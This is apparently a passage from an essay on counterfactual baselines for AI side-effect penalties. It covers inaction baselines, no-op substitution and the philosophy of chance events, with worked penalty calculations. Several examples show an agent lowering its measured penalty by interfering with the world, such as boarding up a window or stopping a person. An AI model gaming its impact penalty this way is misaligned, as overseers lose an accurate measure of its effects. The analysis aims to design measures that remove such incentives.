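An abrupt change can't distort the starting-state baseline, because the starting state actually occurred. In the baseline where nobody switches the agent on, the agent hasn't written any plans that its inaction could contradict. Only the failed start needs explaining, and a chance failure of a kind the staff have seen before can explain it.

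Substituting no-ops from the first step is usually safe for the initial inaction baseline, since the agent hasn't planned anything yet. The no-op should stop the agent's deliberation as well as its actions, as switching it off would. Otherwise, the imagined agent keeps posting plans it never carries out, which creates a new mismatch at every step. Even without such plans, people might find an agent that is on but idle all day more puzzling than one that never started. If their reaction would affect the baseline, the lost start signal is the safer choice.

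The stepwise inaction baseline is the most vulnerable to this distortion, because it introduces a new abrupt change just after each of the agent's decisions. Substituting a no-op is safe in the gridworld experiments, where nothing reads the agent's deliberation, and for a deployed agent if its reasoning is private and nobody is predicting its behavior closely. Otherwise the designer should resample the plan together with the action, or use a pause that people already expect.

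This matters more with rollouts, because the safety program might take several steps to shut the plant down, and the baseline would then include that delayed reaction to the abrupt change.

Krakovna proposes restarting the baseline at each task reward. If the reward comes when the agent finishes a task, the baseline branches off when people would expect the agent to stop, so the bump is likely to be smaller than one in the middle of a task.

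With a default policy, the risk depends on how visibly the default differs from what the agent had announced. If a car planned to follow the road and the default also follows the road, nobody will notice a change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action that designers can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. For the cooling loop, a baseline policy could respond to the posted command by withdrawing it and calling the operator, but a fixed instruction to send nothing could not. If the default cannot withdraw the plan, it should take over before the agent posts one.

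Whichever construction designers use, they should choose it before they know the penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the no-op part of the contract, so that the company operating an agent can't pick a more favorable one after seeing the charge. In the cooling example, a company that could choose freely would use the operator's shift as the baseline when the agent runs normally, which gives a penalty of 0. If the agent caused a shutdown, the company would switch to the sudden stop, which reduces the penalty from 10 to 1.

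The same proposal doesn't penalize internal reasoning or text generation. That is reasonable as long as nobody acts on the text. In the cooling plant, posting a command can trigger an emergency shutdown even if the agent never sends it, so the plan itself can have side effects.

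## Which chance events to hold fixed

Even after designers decide when the counterfactual history branches off and how the agent comes to do nothing, that history can still contain chance events. For example, a coin in the air at the branch point may or may not land the same way in both histories.

The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser raised this problem with an example about a bet. Someone tosses a coin whose result is not determined in advance. While it is in the air, you decline to bet on heads, and then it lands heads. It seems obvious that you would have won if you had bet on heads, but that is true only if the coin also lands heads in the history where you bet.

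Lewis's ranking of possible worlds doesn't give this result. In one world you bet and the coin lands heads, and in another you bet and it lands tails. Both share our past and need the same small miracle to make you bet. As Schaffer (2004) argues in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, each matches our world in one respect. The heads world keeps the result of the toss, while the tails world keeps the fact that you win nothing. Either fact could have the wider consequences, so the ranking supports only the weaker claim that you might have won.

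### Schaffer's rule

Schaffer proposes counting a match with the actual world only if the matching facts are causally independent of the supposed event. The toss doesn't depend on your bet, so it stays heads, but your winnings can change because they do depend on the bet. The rule also applies to Elga's world, where the fried egg forms out of slime. That world matches the actual future, but the match doesn't count because that future depends on whether Gretta cracked the egg.

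This threatens to make Lewis's theory circular, since he analyzes causation in terms of counterfactuals. Schaffer accepts that causation and counterfactuals could not then both be defined in non-causal terms, but he doubts that concepts have such definitions anyway. Each concept can still help explain the other. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington would instead give up explaining causation through counterfactuals.

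The circularity isn't a problem for a designer who already has a causal model, but some causal information is needed. *counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who guesses how a coin will land. If we change her guess, we could hold fixed either how the coin lands or whether her guess matches it. The second choice implies that a different guess would have changed how the coin landed, and only a causal model rules that choice out.

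### Doubts about the coin

Michael Slote, who published Morgenbesser's example, thought that the intuition was mistaken and that the coin might have landed differently. Edgington replies with a lottery that your rival wins at odds of a million to one, moments after you could have scratched your nose but didn't. On Slote's view, if you had scratched it, your rival would almost certainly have lost.

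Loewenstein (2021), in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, sides with Slote. Ordinary intuitions about pure chance may be unreliable, because most events people deal with have many visible causes. Loewenstein also argues that Schaffer's rule holds too much fixed. Suppose Susan pressed the button on a coin-tossing machine and got heads. If Lucky had pressed it instead, the coin might well have landed tails. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button, so whether the coin lands heads *rather than* tails seems causally independent of who presses it. The rule would then hold heads fixed even if Lucky had pressed the button.

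Bennett's version of the rule depends on whether two events lie on the same causal chain. Lucky's press would start a new chain, so its result is not held fixed, while a bet would not change Susan's chain, so her result is. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases. Loewenstein calls the rule ad hoc, because neither chain influences which side comes up.

In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2021) bases an argument on infinitely many isolated coins that all happen to land heads. A pattern is normal if it has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. If all the coins except one had landed in a normal pattern, the remaining coin should still have landed heads. But one coin can't change whether an infinite pattern is normal, so this is equivalent to supposing that the whole set had landed in a normal pattern. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so if the whole set had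 landed in a normal pattern, every coin would still have landed heads, which is impossible because a normal pattern includes tails.

The argument assumes that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, and it uses a supposition that many different combinations of results could satisfy. A designer who replaces an agent's action with a no-op sets one variable to one value, so the paradox doesn't arise for a baseline defined that way.

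### Inferring the chance variables

Pearl's procedure for structural causal models makes the choice explicit. It has three steps:

1. Infer the values of the chance variables from what actually happened.
2. Intervene by replacing the equation for the action.
3. Predict the result by solving the equations with the inferred values.

For the bet, Schwarz uses the equation $W := B \cdot H$, where $B$ is 1 if you bet on heads, $H$ is 1 if the coin lands heads, and $W$ is 1 if you win. In fact you didn't bet on heads and the coin landed heads, so $B=0$ and $H=1$. Setting $B$ to 1 and keeping $H$ at 1 gives $W=1$.

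Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a storm will come and break a window, and that nothing the agent does affects the storm. The penalty is 10 if the window is broken in one history and intact in the other. In the baseline the agent leaves the window alone. A designer could use the same storm in both histories, draw a new one for the baseline, or compare only the probabilities:

$$10 \times \big|P(\text{broken}) - P(\text{broken in the baseline})\big|.$$

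| What the agent does | Storm held fixed | Storm redrawn | Distributions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the window alone | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Breaks the window | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Boards it up so that no storm can break it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are expected penalties. If the storm is redrawn and the agent leaves the window alone, there is a $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ chance that the storm comes in only one history. The agent can reduce its penalty from 1.8 to 1 by boarding up the window, so redrawing brings back interference even though the baseline is inaction. Counting only losses doesn't help, since boarding up then reduces the penalty from 0.9 to 0. Comparing the single actual result with a distribution of possible baselines also brings back interference. The last column avoids this because it compares two distributions.

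Sometimes the designer can't see the storm and has to infer it. Suppose a careless agent has a 20% chance of breaking the window, and someone later finds it broken. The probability that a storm came is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.36.$$

The window would therefore have been broken anyway with probability 0.36, and the expected penalty for this run is about 6.4.

Holding the storm fixed and comparing distributions give different penalties when an agent swaps one risk for another. Suppose the agent boards up the window but has a 10% chance of putting a ladder through the glass first. The window is as likely to break as before, so comparing distributions gives no penalty. With the storm held fixed, the expected penalty is 1.8, because in 18% of cases the window breaks in one history but not the other. Similarly, the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare have equal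 survival rates, but different patients die under each.

### When no experiment can settle the answer

The storm was easy to hold fixed because the agent had no influence on it. Suppose instead that a cat has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase whether or not a robot moves. The cat might knock it over on the same occasions in both cases, or on entirely different occasions. No experiment could distinguish these two possibilities, but the expected penalty for moving is 0 under the first and 2 under the second.

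*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) uses an abstract example of this kind to examine a dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl assumes that hidden variables always settle what would have happened, even if we can't find out what they are. Dawid replies that such variables may not correspond to anything real, and that the counterfactual is then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid about the variables but still gives the counterfactual a probability. Under Beckers's approach, a chance event keeps its actual result if its causes are the same in both histories. If its causes differ, we draw a new result from the event's ordinary probabilities.

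This rule keeps Morgenbesser's coin at heads and leaves the result open if Lucky presses the button, provided the model lists the person who presses it among the causes. Not all formal theories hold the coin's result fixed. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) considers a tossed coin that landed heads. The statement "if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads" is false in its framework but true on Beckers's account.

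Beckers's rule requires a new draw for the cat, because the robot's movement is one of the causes of what the cat does. The expected penalty for moving is then 1.8, even though moving doesn't change the risk to the vase. Comparing distributions gives a penalty of 0 and doesn't require the designer to decide what the cat would have done on this occasion. Another option is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of each counterfactual transition.

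### Reusing a random seed

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with one particular history. In the supplement to their 2020 paper on future tasks, they give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to stop her when she would knock it over, and not to break the vase when she wouldn't. An average over everything she might have done can't express both requirements. They suggest conditioning on the environment's random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its random draws, and applying their test for an interference incentive to each seed separately.

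They say it is unclear how to hold chance events fixed outside a simulator, and even inside one it takes some care. If every event takes the next number from a single list of random numbers, an action that uses one extra number shifts the numbers for all later events. The person might then knock over the vase only because the agent opened a drawer. To hold her behavior fixed, the simulator needs a separate list for her.

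### SafeLife's two distributions

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) compares distributions instead. SafeLife is a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. An agent earns points by adding or removing cells, and may disrupt other patterns as it does so. Some levels contain spawners, which create living cells at random.

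When the dynamics are random or chaotic, many different states could occur without the agent, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare distributions of states. They run a copy of the level without the agent for as many steps as the agent took, then record the next 1,000 states. They also record the 1,000 states that follow the agent's own run. For each square, they calculate how often it held each type of cell in each recording. They compare the two sets of frequencies using the earth-mover distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Two random patterns with similar densities are a small distance apart, even if no single state appears in both.

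The method has some sampling error. The distance between two runs without an agent is exactly zero if nothing is random, but with spawners it is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of states, reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

Each distribution comes from one long run. This works if patterns settle down or keep fluctuating in the same way, so that a long stretch of one run represents all runs. It wouldn't work for the window, which would be broken in all 1,000 states if a storm had broken it and intact in all of them if no storm came. The method would in effect redraw the storm and give an expected penalty of 1.8 for leaving the window alone. Estimating the distribution for a one-off event requires many separate runs. Wainwright and Eckersley intended their measure for testing agents at the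 end of an episode, and left open which baseline is best for training.

### When every action changes the weather

The storm example assumed that the agent does not affect the storm. That is reasonable for a storm in the next hour but not for one next month, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. Schaffer notes a similar problem with the coin. The sound of someone placing a bet would slightly disturb a real coin in the air, and people tend to change their minds about the example once they realize this.

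If nearly everything the agent does affects next month's weather, then Schaffer's rule doesn't allow us to hold that weather fixed, so the storm is effectively redrawn. An agent that merely walks to the shop would then have an expected penalty of 1.8 for a window it never touched, and could reduce that penalty by boarding up the window.

Naiff and Goel's proposal to penalize only foreseeable effects solves this. The agent can't tell whether its walk makes a storm more or less likely, so it predicts a 10% chance of a storm whether or not it walks, and receives no penalty. This method again compares distributions, but takes the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs.

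But an effect can be predictable without mattering to anyone. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if effects were measured by the mass displaced. The deviation measure therefore has to give more weight to the effects people care about.

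### Randomness in language models

If other agents in the environment run on language models, the baseline also has to include what they would have done. One way to model how a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) is to add a separate noise value from a Gumbel distribution to each option's log probability and pick the option with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating alternative versions of student writing, stores these noise values and reuses them after changing the model's input.

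Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that holding this noise fixed often gives poor counterfactual actions. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious.

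With invented probabilities and noise values, the calculation might look like this:

| Option | Noise | Probability with bear | Total with bear | Probability with lion | Total with lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.51 | 0.5 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | **0.81** | 0.2 | **−0.11** |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.80 | 0.3 | −0.80 |

The agent picks "2" again and faces the lion, because the noise pushes it toward the label "2" rather than toward the cautious action. If we average over all the noise values that would have made it hide from the bear, it faces the lion 40% of the time, compared with 20% without any information about the bear.

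Pona and colleagues add a variable for what an action means in its context, such as whether it is cautious. They then apply the three steps to that variable:

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning of the observed action, ignoring which tokens expressed it.
2. Use this noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions with that meaning according to their usual probabilities.

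If the second step predicts caution, the agent picks option 1 with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and option 3 with probability 0.375. The method needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its internals.

They tested it on short biographies and Reddit comments. For the biographies, they altered GPT-2 XL internally to make it write about women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. For the comments, they changed the last token of the prompt and checked whether the emotion stayed the same. The table shows how often the most likely category changed, for categories chosen in advance and for those that another language model found.

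| Test | Chosen categories: abstract method | Chosen categories: token noise | Found categories: abstract method | Found categories: token noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The method did better in every comparison, partly because the test measures whether a category stays the same and the method is built to preserve it. The models are also small and old by current standards. Pona and colleagues also compared how similar the texts from repeated samples were to one another, which is less directly tied to the categories, and their method did better 72% to 82% of the time. They acknowledge that the method needs many samples and that suitable categories can be hard to define. The choice of categories matters for a baseline because an agent that hid from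 the bear was cautious but may also have been disobeying an order, and the designer has to decide which of these carries over to the lion.

Beckers's rule would avoid that decision. He treats language models as genuinely random and disregards the program that generates their random numbers, so changing the prompt requires a new draw. The agent would then be cautious with the lion 80% of the time, whatever it did with the bear. That probability is enough for a penalty that compares distributions, which doesn't depend on what another agent would have done on one particular occasion.
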